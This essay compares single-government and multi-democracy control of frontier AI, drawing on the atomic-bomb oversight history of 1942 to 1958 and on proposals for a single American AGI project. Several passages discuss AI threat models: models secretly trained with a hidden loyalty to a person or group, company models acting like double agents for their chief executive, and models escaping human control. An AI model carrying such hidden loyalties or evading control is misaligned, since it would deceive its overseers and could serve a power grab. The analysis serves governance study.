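# One Government or Several Democracies in Control of Frontier AI: Checks and Balances after AGI

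## The question, and what counts as a check

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. If these systems come to do most of the work people now do, including that of soldiers, analysts and civil servants, whoever can give orders to those companies will hold a power that the people who wrote today's constitutions never had to consider. One arrangement is single-government control, in which one national government can direct every company that builds frontier AI. The alternative is distributed control, in which several democratic governments each hold some power over frontier AI that the others cannot take away at will.

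Suppose a president tells a company to build a system that picks out the organisers of protests from phone records. Under single-government control, whether the order is carried out depends only on the country's own courts, legislators, officials, journalists, managers and voters. Under distributed control, a second government might host the data centre and a third might have a vote on what the company trains, and either could delay the order. They could also delay an urgent defence against a cyberattack, which is one reason some people who fear abuse of power still prefer a single government.

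### Labs, weights and compute

A frontier lab is a company or public body that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Several are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well and at lower cost.

Training a model produces its weights, a file of the numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without its maker's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The research group Epoch AI tracks this practice in *Open-weight models* and reports that since January 2026 the best published models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A government that controls the frontier labs therefore has a lead of some months, and the value of that lead depends on how fast AI is improving.

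Compute is the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run a model. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses of chips that draw as much power as small cities. A data centre cannot be copied like a file, and it always stands on some government's territory.

As of December 2026 the American government has far more authority over frontier labs than any other democracy does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power used by five of the largest developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. All five are American companies or belong to one, though DeepMind has its headquarters in London and is also subject to British law. OpenAI and Anthropic own very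 little of their hardware and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so Washington can exert authority over them both directly and through those firms.

The companies that own AI compute may matter more than the labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned 71% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch also estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. China's labs are under the authority of the Chinese government. Since China is not a democracy, it enters the comparison mainly as the rival people cite when they argue for developing AI quickly.

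### How many labs, and how many governments

Competition between labs divides commercial power, but people often treat it as if it divided political power too. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers while one president can give orders to all three, they are still under one government. The competition may even help that government, because a lab that refuses an order has rivals who might accept it. The number of labs and the number of governments that can command them vary independently, which gives four combinations of one or several.

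| | One government in control | Several governments with power |
|---|---|---|
| **One lab** | A single national project | A joint project, which several states govern under a treaty |
| **Several labs** | Roughly the United States in 2026 | Democracies with labs or leverage of their own |

A single national project would merge the labs. Supporters defend this on security grounds, while critics oppose it as a concentration of power. In a joint project, the member states would decide together what the one lab trains and who may use the result. The remaining combination needs no common institution. Each democracy would have its own lab or control a chokepoint, which is a step in the AI supply chain that few countries can perform and others cannot quickly replace.

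"Control" also covers very different amounts of power. A government that owns a lab holds the weights, employs the staff and picks the director. A government that commands a lab can order it to do particular things, but the lab stays privately owned. Under licensing, the lab may not train, release or sell a model until the government agrees. Under a veto, the lab may do any of these things unless the government objects.

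A government that owns or commands a lab can make it do something, whereas one that can only license or veto can, strictly speaking, stop things but not order the protest-tracking system. Some lawyers would caution against relying too heavily on this distinction, since an official who can withhold a licence can also demand something in return for granting it.

[Correction to the sentence just above: it should read "In practice the line blurs, since an official who can withhold a licence can also name a price for it." The mention of lawyers had no source behind it.]

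A government can also begin to take control without using any formal power. The LessWrong post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (March 2025) describes a scenario in which two officials visit each lab and ask, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress. If a lab declined, the government could use existing export and security laws.

The U.S. government has since gone further than visits. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues for a larger government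 role, saying that the security of the labs is a national responsibility and should not be a private business decision.

### Means and motives

Democracies usually guard against concentrated power by dividing it. Montesquieu, in *On the Spirit of the Laws* (1748), distinguished making laws, carrying them out and judging cases, and held that liberty ends when one person or body does all three. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical ones and enforce them tyrannically. Montesquieu did not think separation was enough, so he also gave the branches powers over each other, such as the executive's veto on legislation and the legislature's right to examine how the executive carries out its laws (Vile 1998, *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*).

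In *The Federalist 47*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison called the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if the holders were elected. He read Montesquieu as allowing the branches to overlap, provided that whoever holds the whole power of one does not also exercise the whole power of another. By that test, a president who can command every AI lab is not yet a tyrant, because Congress still approves spending and judges still decide cases. But AI could let the executive do without people whose cooperation it now needs.

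A week later, in *The Federalist 51*, Madison asked what keeps the branches apart in practice. He answered that those who run each branch need both the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to resist the others. Neither is enough alone. A legislature whose majority owes its seats to the president may have full power to investigate him but not want to. An official may want to stop an order but be unable to, because the work can go ahead without them. Madison also wanted the defence to match the danger of attack, so a check that was adequate against a government staffed by humans may be too weak against one with millions of AI workers.

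In the same essay, Madison praised the "double security" of a federation, where state and national governments restrain each other while each also restrains itself. Several democracies with power over AI would add a similar second layer of restraint. But Madison distrusted any protector outside the society it protected, because it might back an unjust majority or turn on everyone. American states and the federal government answer to overlapping electorates under one constitution, while a foreign ally answers to its own voters and may have interests that have little to do with the rights of Americans.

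A government can be limited by internal checks, which come from its own country's courts, legislatures, officials, press, companies and voters, and by external checks, which come from other states. An external check can survive the capture of every domestic institution, but the other state needs its own means and motives to act. An ally that depends on American models or American protection may be short of both.

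### Accountability, and five questions

Checks stop or slow actions. Accountability is a narrower concept. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, though they need not follow every time.

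This rules out several things that are often called checks. A lab that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but it is not accountable unless some particular body can question the report and act on it. A power to give orders doesn't count by itself either. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among others, and as mostly backward-looking, because the account comes after the deed. That is a serious limitation where the deed might be irreversible, as with stolen weights or a seizure of power, so the ability to refuse beforehand is needed as well.

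Five questions, put to any arrangement, cover both:

1. Who can see the decision?
2. Who can demand reasons for it?
3. Who can refuse to carry it out?
4. Who can reverse it?
5. Who can remove the person who made it?

Different people may hold these powers. A court can often reverse a decision without being able to remove the minister who took it, and an engineer can refuse an order without being entitled to hear the reasons for it. It also matters whether the people who hold these powers are independent of the decider. If a president can dismiss everyone who is able to see, question or refuse an order, they are a weak check, however many of them there are.

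### The case for one government

Someone who cares about accountability might still want one government in charge, because voters can elect and dismiss a president and a legislature. They did not choose the head of OpenAI or Google, and all they can do in response is stop buying the product. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argues bluntly that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs.

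Responsibility is also easier to place when one government is in charge. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Five governments running a lab by committee would have that problem badly, and each could tell its voters that the others had insisted. A lab that answered to five governments separately would have the reverse problem, which Bovens calls "many eyes", because each would judge it by different standards.

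In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a reason to think private control could become worse than undemocratic. She observes that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, for instance to find software flaws before attackers do. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so none is indispensable. That could change in an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. If research ran ten times faster, for example, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on a single company's models, because nothing else could defend against those models. If the company had trained them to obey its chief executive, the state would be like a government staffed by double agents. The company could also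 keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

The argument depends on fast progress, as Cotra acknowledges. If progress is slower, the rivals catch up and the dependence never forms. Her conclusion that private companies should not have the power of states also does not by itself justify giving that power to a state. A government with exclusive use of the leading system would have all the power Cotra fears in a company, and it would also have an army. Cotra proposes that companies be required to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party verifying both. She is wary of deliberately keeping several companies level, since a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. One reader, Linch, answered that partial or full nationalisation was more likely, with the executive branch shaping what the models are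 trained to value, and found that prospect worrying too.

Adam Thierer objects to government control for a different reason. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership. That is a fair reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not answer Cotra's argument, which depends on a feedback loop that earlier technologies lacked.

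The strongest argument for a single government is its claim to democratic legitimacy, which depends on voters being able to judge what was done in their name. Voters can remove a president, which answers the fifth question, but the first is harder to answer. When Conner wrote about the American licensing system in October 2026, the administration had not published its framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it barred labs from sharing them with foreign governments.

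## The American atomic monopoly, 1942 to 1958

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for one democracy alone having a decisive technology, and for voters being unable to judge what their government was doing with it. The United States built the bomb in a secret wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. From 1946 it also withheld the technology from Britain, which had helped to develop it. The Manhattan Project is at least as relevant to the oversight of AI as to the speed of its development, which is what people have in mind when they call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

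### Paying for the bomb

A president needs Congress to fund a programme, but this check did not stop the War Department from developing the atomic bomb in secret. The department at first used money that Congress had voted for other purposes, such as the Army's engineers. By 1944 the project needed more than this method could supply. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024), the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says that officials then asked a few congressional leaders to slip $800 million into a military spending bill, under the heading "expediting production", and to limit discussion of it. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the line.

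She puts the number of legislators who knew at seven or eight, out of 531 in Congress. Two scholars quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describe a different, smaller group, the chairmen of four committees.

Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee on waste and corruption in war production, came close to discovering the atomic bomb project. In June 1943 his committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building a plutonium plant. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him on 17 June and asked him to leave the plant alone, according to *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009). The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* adds that Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. Truman dropped the inquiry on the strength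 of Stimson's assurance, which he had no way to check.

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman on the subcommittee that approved the Army's money, was harder to put off. By February 1945 the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that he had talked Engel out of a visit a year earlier, but that Engel was now threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson had told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was, only that it was the department's most secret and most important one. He recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy him for a while. He also suggested that congressional leaders pick four members "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to tour the sites.

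This fell well short of accountability in Bovens's sense. Patterson claimed not to know what he was asking Congress to fund, then proposed showing it only to a few members who could keep it secret. Engel eventually toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that the visitors liked the plant so much that they offered more money, though Edmondson advises some skepticism about Groves's stories.

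The obvious defence of all this is that it saved time. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, describes secrecy as a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations" and put hundreds of millions of dollars into untried processes. The Allies were afraid that Germany would get there first. But according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), that fear ended in 1944, when an Allied mission found how little progress the Germans had made, and Patterson was still fending off Engel in February 1945.

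The secrecy also hid the project from Congress better than from spies. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon, Stalin already knew about it from Soviet agents.

When voters re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944, neither they nor Truman, his running mate, knew that the project existed. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Stimson mentioned the project to Truman soon afterwards but did not press the subject. On 24 April he wrote in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945) that Truman ought to hear about it "without much further delay", and he and Groves briefed him fully the next day. For almost two weeks, the one elected official with authority over the bomb knew of it only in outline,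 and his subordinates chose when to tell him more.

### The Atomic Energy Act

After Hiroshima all of Congress knew about the project, and the argument turned to who should be in charge of it. The War Department drafted the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which would have given sweeping powers to a commission whose members the president could hardly remove. Many of the project's scientists objected. Truman endorsed the bill and then privately withdrew his support, partly because it would have reduced his own authority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, wrote the replacement, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

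Section 5 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Private researchers who lawfully produced such material later would be compensated but could not keep title to it. Section 4 made the Commission the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. An equivalent law for AI would make the weights of every frontier model federal property on the day training finished.

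The president appointed the Commission's five full-time members with the Senate's consent. After a transition they served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1935 the Supreme Court had ruled that similar wording protected members of another agency from dismissal over policy, so the commissioners had some formal independence.

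They had much less when it came to weapons. Under section 6 the Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, and he could order it to deliver them to the armed forces. If the military thought the Commission was neglecting its needs, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could appeal to the president, whose decision was final. The scientists had campaigned for civilian control of the bomb, which in practice meant mainly control by the president.

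Section 10 created a category called "restricted data". It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. A physicist's own calculation could fall under the rule as soon as it existed, even if nobody had stamped it secret. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. Except in an emergency, the Commission could not employ anyone until the FBI had reported on their character, associations and loyalty.

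Congress kept some ordinary safeguards. Section 14 let courts review the Commission's actions, and section 17 required a report to Congress every January and July. But section 19 let Congress appropriate some funds that the Commission could account for by its own certification alone.

### The committee that was meant to watch

Congress as a whole could not oversee the atomic program, because most of its 531 members were not allowed to see restricted data. Section 15 therefore created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. Every atomic bill went through the committee. It could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts, and the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It employed about 20 staff, twice what the rules of 1946 allowed an ordinary committee.

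The committee made little use of these powers in its first three years. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a January 1949 speech in which McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, said he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. The law seems to have entitled him to that number. Either the committee had failed to ask for it or the Commission had failed to provide it.

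The Soviet test led McMahon, the committee's chairman, whose job was to question the atomic programme, to press for a bigger one. Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the American monopoly had ended, according to *Making the H-Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. McMahon disagreed in a long letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*. He wrote that opponents of an all-out effort were so horrified that they had "lost contact with common sense and reality", and calculated that one large hydrogen bomb could do the work of 143 ordinary ones. He also urged Truman to put the whole matter before the public and the United Nations, so he did not favour secrecy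 for its own sake. Truman approved the weapon in 1950.

Over the next decade the committee became very powerful. From 1951 the Commission had to put any plan to share restricted data abroad before the committee for thirty days. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Commission from 1953, withheld information from the committee, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser, and the committee fought him for years. It confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he promised to run the agency as the committee wished, and he later sided with the committee against the president's budget policy. The Congressional Research Service cites an observer who credits the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine when the Navy opposed it.

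The committee was therefore a strong check on the executive, but it only weakly restrained the bomb programme. In Madison's terms, it had ample means to restrain the programme but little motive, because its members shared what the scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called a "positive sense of mission", and that mission was to expand atomic energy. The committee had also begun to take part in decisions, so it could not easily judge them. Craig Hosmer, one of its members, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission.

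The rest of Congress could not easily judge the committee either, because it guarded its information. Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but learned how many atomic weapons the military had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. A less committed body might never have mastered the subject or faced down Strauss, and Congress was better informed than in 1944. But criticism had to come from outside, largely from people worried about reactor safety and the spread of atomic weapons, and Congress did not abolish the committee until 1977.

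### Britain's veto, and how it lost it

British scientists did important early work on the bomb, but Britain lacked the resources to build one while fighting for survival. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement*. They promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". On paper, this gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. In July 1945 Britain consented to its use against Japan.

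Britain could do little to enforce this veto. The two leaders had agreed that duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources, so the plants were in North America, and British scientists had already shared what they knew. The two men had also kept the agreement from their legislatures. Unaware of it, Congress passed the 1946 Act, which barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government or exchanging information even on industrial uses. When members of the Joint Committee learned of the British veto in 1947, leading senators found it intolerable. Britain, which badly needed American economic aid, gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for limited technical cooperation.

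The senators' objection, an internal check, had removed the ally's veto, an external one. Their case was reasonable, since no American voter or legislator had ever agreed to let a foreign government decide how the country defended itself. Anyone designing distributed control of AI would face the same objection, and an ally's veto based on a private understanding between two leaders is unlikely to survive it.

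In November 1950 Truman told reporters that the use of the bomb in Korea was under active consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington and came home with a statement that the president hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed. Britain got a stronger commitment where it had something physical to offer, the airfields that American bombers were using. In January 1952 the two governments announced that they would decide jointly on any use of those bases in an emergency.

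Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own bomb, which it tested off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which persuaded many in Washington that they needed their allies' scientists. In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own weapons, and that July the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement. It is hard to say how much Sputnik contributed to this, but Britain would not have qualified without its own weapons programme.

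Britain became the second democracy to build nuclear weapons, but it did so largely in secret. A handful of ministers decided to build the bomb in January 1947, Parliament heard of it sixteen months later in a brief answer to a question, and Attlee's government hid the cost from the public. Britain gained leverage over Washington, but British voters had no more say than American voters had had during the war.

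### The international alternative

In April 1945 Groves wrote in his *Memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson* that if the United States kept its lead "its future will be much safer". Two days later Stimson warned Truman that the lead could not last. Stimson's view led to the most ambitious proposal of the period, an American plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to plants, and inspect and license the rest. Once controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

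The Soviet Union wanted to reverse Baruch's sequence by banning and destroying the bombs before discussing inspection. It had reasons to distrust his plan. The United States would keep its weapons and knowledge through every stage while inspectors worked inside Soviet territory, and a body in which America's friends had a majority could then vote to punish the Soviet Union. The Americans likewise saw little reason to disarm on a promise. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet agreement. Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb programme, so a better offer might have failed too.

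The 1946 Act allowed for international control of atomic energy. Under section 8, any treaty that the Senate approved would override the Act wherever the two conflicted, and the ban on industrial exchanges would end once Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress never made that declaration. The failure of the plan for international control is weak evidence against a joint AI project among democracies, because the main obstacle was distrust between hostile powers. Britain's exclusion is more worrying for such a project, because Britain and the United States were close allies who had already built the bomb together.

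### Did the bomb enlarge the presidency?

The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the Manhattan Project permanently changed American government. He thought presidents learned from it that they could spend vast sums and run a secret establishment without Congress, and that this practice spread to intelligence agencies, covert operations and undeclared wars. Because a nuclear attack might leave only minutes to respond, the country also came to accept that the president alone should be able to order a launch. Wills thought a president with that authority could claim almost any lesser power.

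Elaine Scarry, in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), made a narrower argument about consent. The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry reads the right to bear arms as a second safeguard, which spreads military force across the population. In a conventional war, legislators have to vote for the war and very large numbers of soldiers, any of whom might refuse, have to agree to fight it. A nuclear war can be fought without that vote or an army. Scarry concluded that the weapons are incompatible with the constitution and that the country should dismantle them.

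One objection to Wills is that the presidency was gaining power long before 1945. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., in *The Imperial Presidency* (1973), traced the expansion of presidential war-making back through Lincoln and Polk, and blamed foreign crises in general. In 1940, before anyone had an atomic bomb, Roosevelt sent destroyers to Britain without asking Congress. The Joint Committee's record is also evidence against the idea that Congress lost control of atomic policy, since for much of the 1950s the executive complained that the committee was pushing it around.

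Presidential control over the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a check on generals, so its history is also less monarchical than it looks. People often cite the 1946 Act as the legal basis for this control, but The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein, points out that the Act covers who makes and holds the weapons, not who may use them. Truman left nearly the whole stockpile with the civilian Commission because he feared that the military might use it too soon. Under Eisenhower the armed forces took custody of most of the stockpile but still could not use the weapons without authority from the president, who could delegate that authority.

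These replies weaken Wills's argument more than Scarry's. Schlesinger's long history suggests that the bomb sped up a change already under way, so Wills probably overstates its effect. Scarry's argument does not depend on who took power from whom. Even if presidents acquired the power to launch for good reasons, they can still kill millions with the cooperation of very few people.

But it was almost the only decision of that kind. In April 1952 Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him, and he gave the mills back. The bomb was no help to him, because it could not make steel, collect taxes or police a street. He still needed people to obey him for that kind of work, which AGI might do instead.

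## The proposal for a single American AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the American government would take charge of AGI much as it had taken charge of nuclear technology. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The labs might work with the Pentagon under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or through a joint venture with the cloud companies.

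Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that no chief executive should command it alone. He pointed out that Americans rely on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain their government's nuclear arsenal, rather than letting private companies keep arsenals of their own. These institutions have lasted for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably had in mind OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

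This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to the companies, but it gives less reason to trust the government with it. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says that a chief executive could overthrow the state without help from the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president if AI had replaced soldiers and officials.

Aschenbrenner suggested in another footnote that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He also wanted Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies to take part, and thought they would provide "helpful checks and balances". His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which is a discouraging precedent because Britain gave up its veto over American use of the atomic bomb in 1948.

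In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea the first of its 32 recommendations, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The Commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would not necessarily mean merging them. Its recommendations did not mention AI safety or how to test the result. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interview with two commissioners, noted that both parties were eager to beat China and that neither Congress nor the administration meant to regulate AI much.

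*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argued for a single project on security grounds, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. If that is right, developing AI faster gains the United States little, because each advance soon reaches China too.

### Legal powers and a possible design

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could centralise AGI, without taking a position on whether it should. The most likely legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept contracts that national defence requires. A president could use it to claim the data centres that frontier training needs. Nobody outside the project could then train a comparable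 model, even though shareholders would still own every lab.

She adds that it is disputed whether the Act authorizes this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. A president can lose such a case, as Truman did after seizing the steel mills. Truman could return the mills, but a government that had copied a model's weights could not convincingly give them back.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a civilian board of technical experts, modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members to that board, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may come from one party. It can only make recommendations, but her board could withhold approval. The project's engineers would have to convince it that a model was safe before they began training it, again after the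 first main phase of training, before staff used it inside the project, and whenever they wanted to give it access to more systems or computing power. Each approval would require a supermajority.

Any technician could halt a training run at once, as any worker can stop a Toyota production line, but keeping it halted would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Staff who thought the project was taking undue risks could bring their case anonymously, through a representative, to a three-person panel. A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could audit how the project handled risk.

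Under this design, many people could see and refuse a dangerous training run. But Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and keeps it out of strategic decisions. The board could stop a president from training a model that might escape human control, but it would have no say if a model worked perfectly and he used it to find the organisers of protests. She acknowledges that a government project would concentrate power, but leaves that problem outside her proposal.

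### What a merger would remove

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one Western project with several. It first argues that a merged project would have more resources than any separate lab, and that fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing by it. For example, a lab's managers might give its model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Engineers at a competing lab could examine the model's behaviour, and their employer might win customers if they found something, but after a merger those engineers would work for the people they suspected.

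Competition also pushes labs to sell better models sooner and at lower prices. A single project would face much less of this pressure and could keep its best systems for itself. Hadshar and Davidson think the public would lose much more than better chatbots, because future systems may greatly expand what people can do. A newspaper or court investigating the project might have only weak models to use.

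A merger would also tie the project more closely to the US government. The government will work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but the president's time is limited, and officials could involve themselves much more deeply in a single project. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to restrain each other.

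Congress might try to address these problems by requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, publish its risk analyses, and refrain from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A lab with close rivals loses customers if it stops selling its best model, even if no official notices. If a single project does the same, someone has to enforce the rule against it, and by then the project may be more powerful than the enforcer. As of December 2024, Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

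Competition is less dependable than this suggests, though. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, as Adam Thierer recounts for the R Street Institute, and held it back despite having close competitors. And when a government controls releases, as Washington now does, access depends on policy even if there are several labs. But a later president could lift such controls in a day, and the labs would still have their own staff and weights, whereas a merger would be much harder to undo.

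### Racing and theft

A merger would end most of the racing between Western labs, and racing can lead labs to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is real but smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project might still race each other and regulation could slow separate labs down. Rivalry also does some good, because labs examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

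The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the labs' compute should speed up the American effort and lengthen its lead, and a country with a long lead can pause without falling behind when the technology becomes dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five large American developers together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, 3.6 times as many as OpenAI had alone. But much of that capacity was serving customers, so a merged project could not have used all of it for research without cutting them off.

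China might respond to an American merger by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and fewer independent teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to hold the American project back by force, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would also find it politically awkward to announce a pause, however long its lead.

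Hadshar and Davidson first call the overall effect on this race unclear, but their final judgement assumes that China would speed up and the race would probably intensify. They admit this may be wrong because China might lack the chips to respond. China's small share of the world's AI compute lends some support to that doubt.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection to prevent theft of its model weights. Aschenbrenner thought that no private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its weights, and that researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and rooms built for secret work. But a single project would also attract more serious attacks, possibly earlier, and if it grew large enough, it would have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate labs combined. Hadshar and Davidson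 conclude that merging the labs would do more to keep weights from weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, than from China, which would have the skill to steal them and a stronger reason to try.

They also see no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several labs, either by providing the security itself or by requiring companies to meet a high standard. They say they are not security experts, and this may be the part of their argument that most needs expert review. If only a single site can be secured against China, having several labs might let China get the weights too.

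### How much weight the verdict can bear

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They have little confidence in this view, but are more certain that nobody else should be confident of the opposite. They think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and would prefer one carefully limited project to several badly regulated ones. In one version they suggest, the single project would do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive phase of training, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies.

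Their verdict depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI. They put that risk below 10% but say many others put it higher. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) quotes one of those others, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

Suppose, for illustration, that merging the labs cut the risk of losing control by a fifth but added two percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. If the risk of losing control started at 5%, merging would reduce it by one point, too little to justify the added risk of dictatorship. If it started at 30%, merging would reduce it by six points and be well worth it. Someone with the higher estimate can therefore accept everything Hadshar and Davidson say about power and still want a merger.

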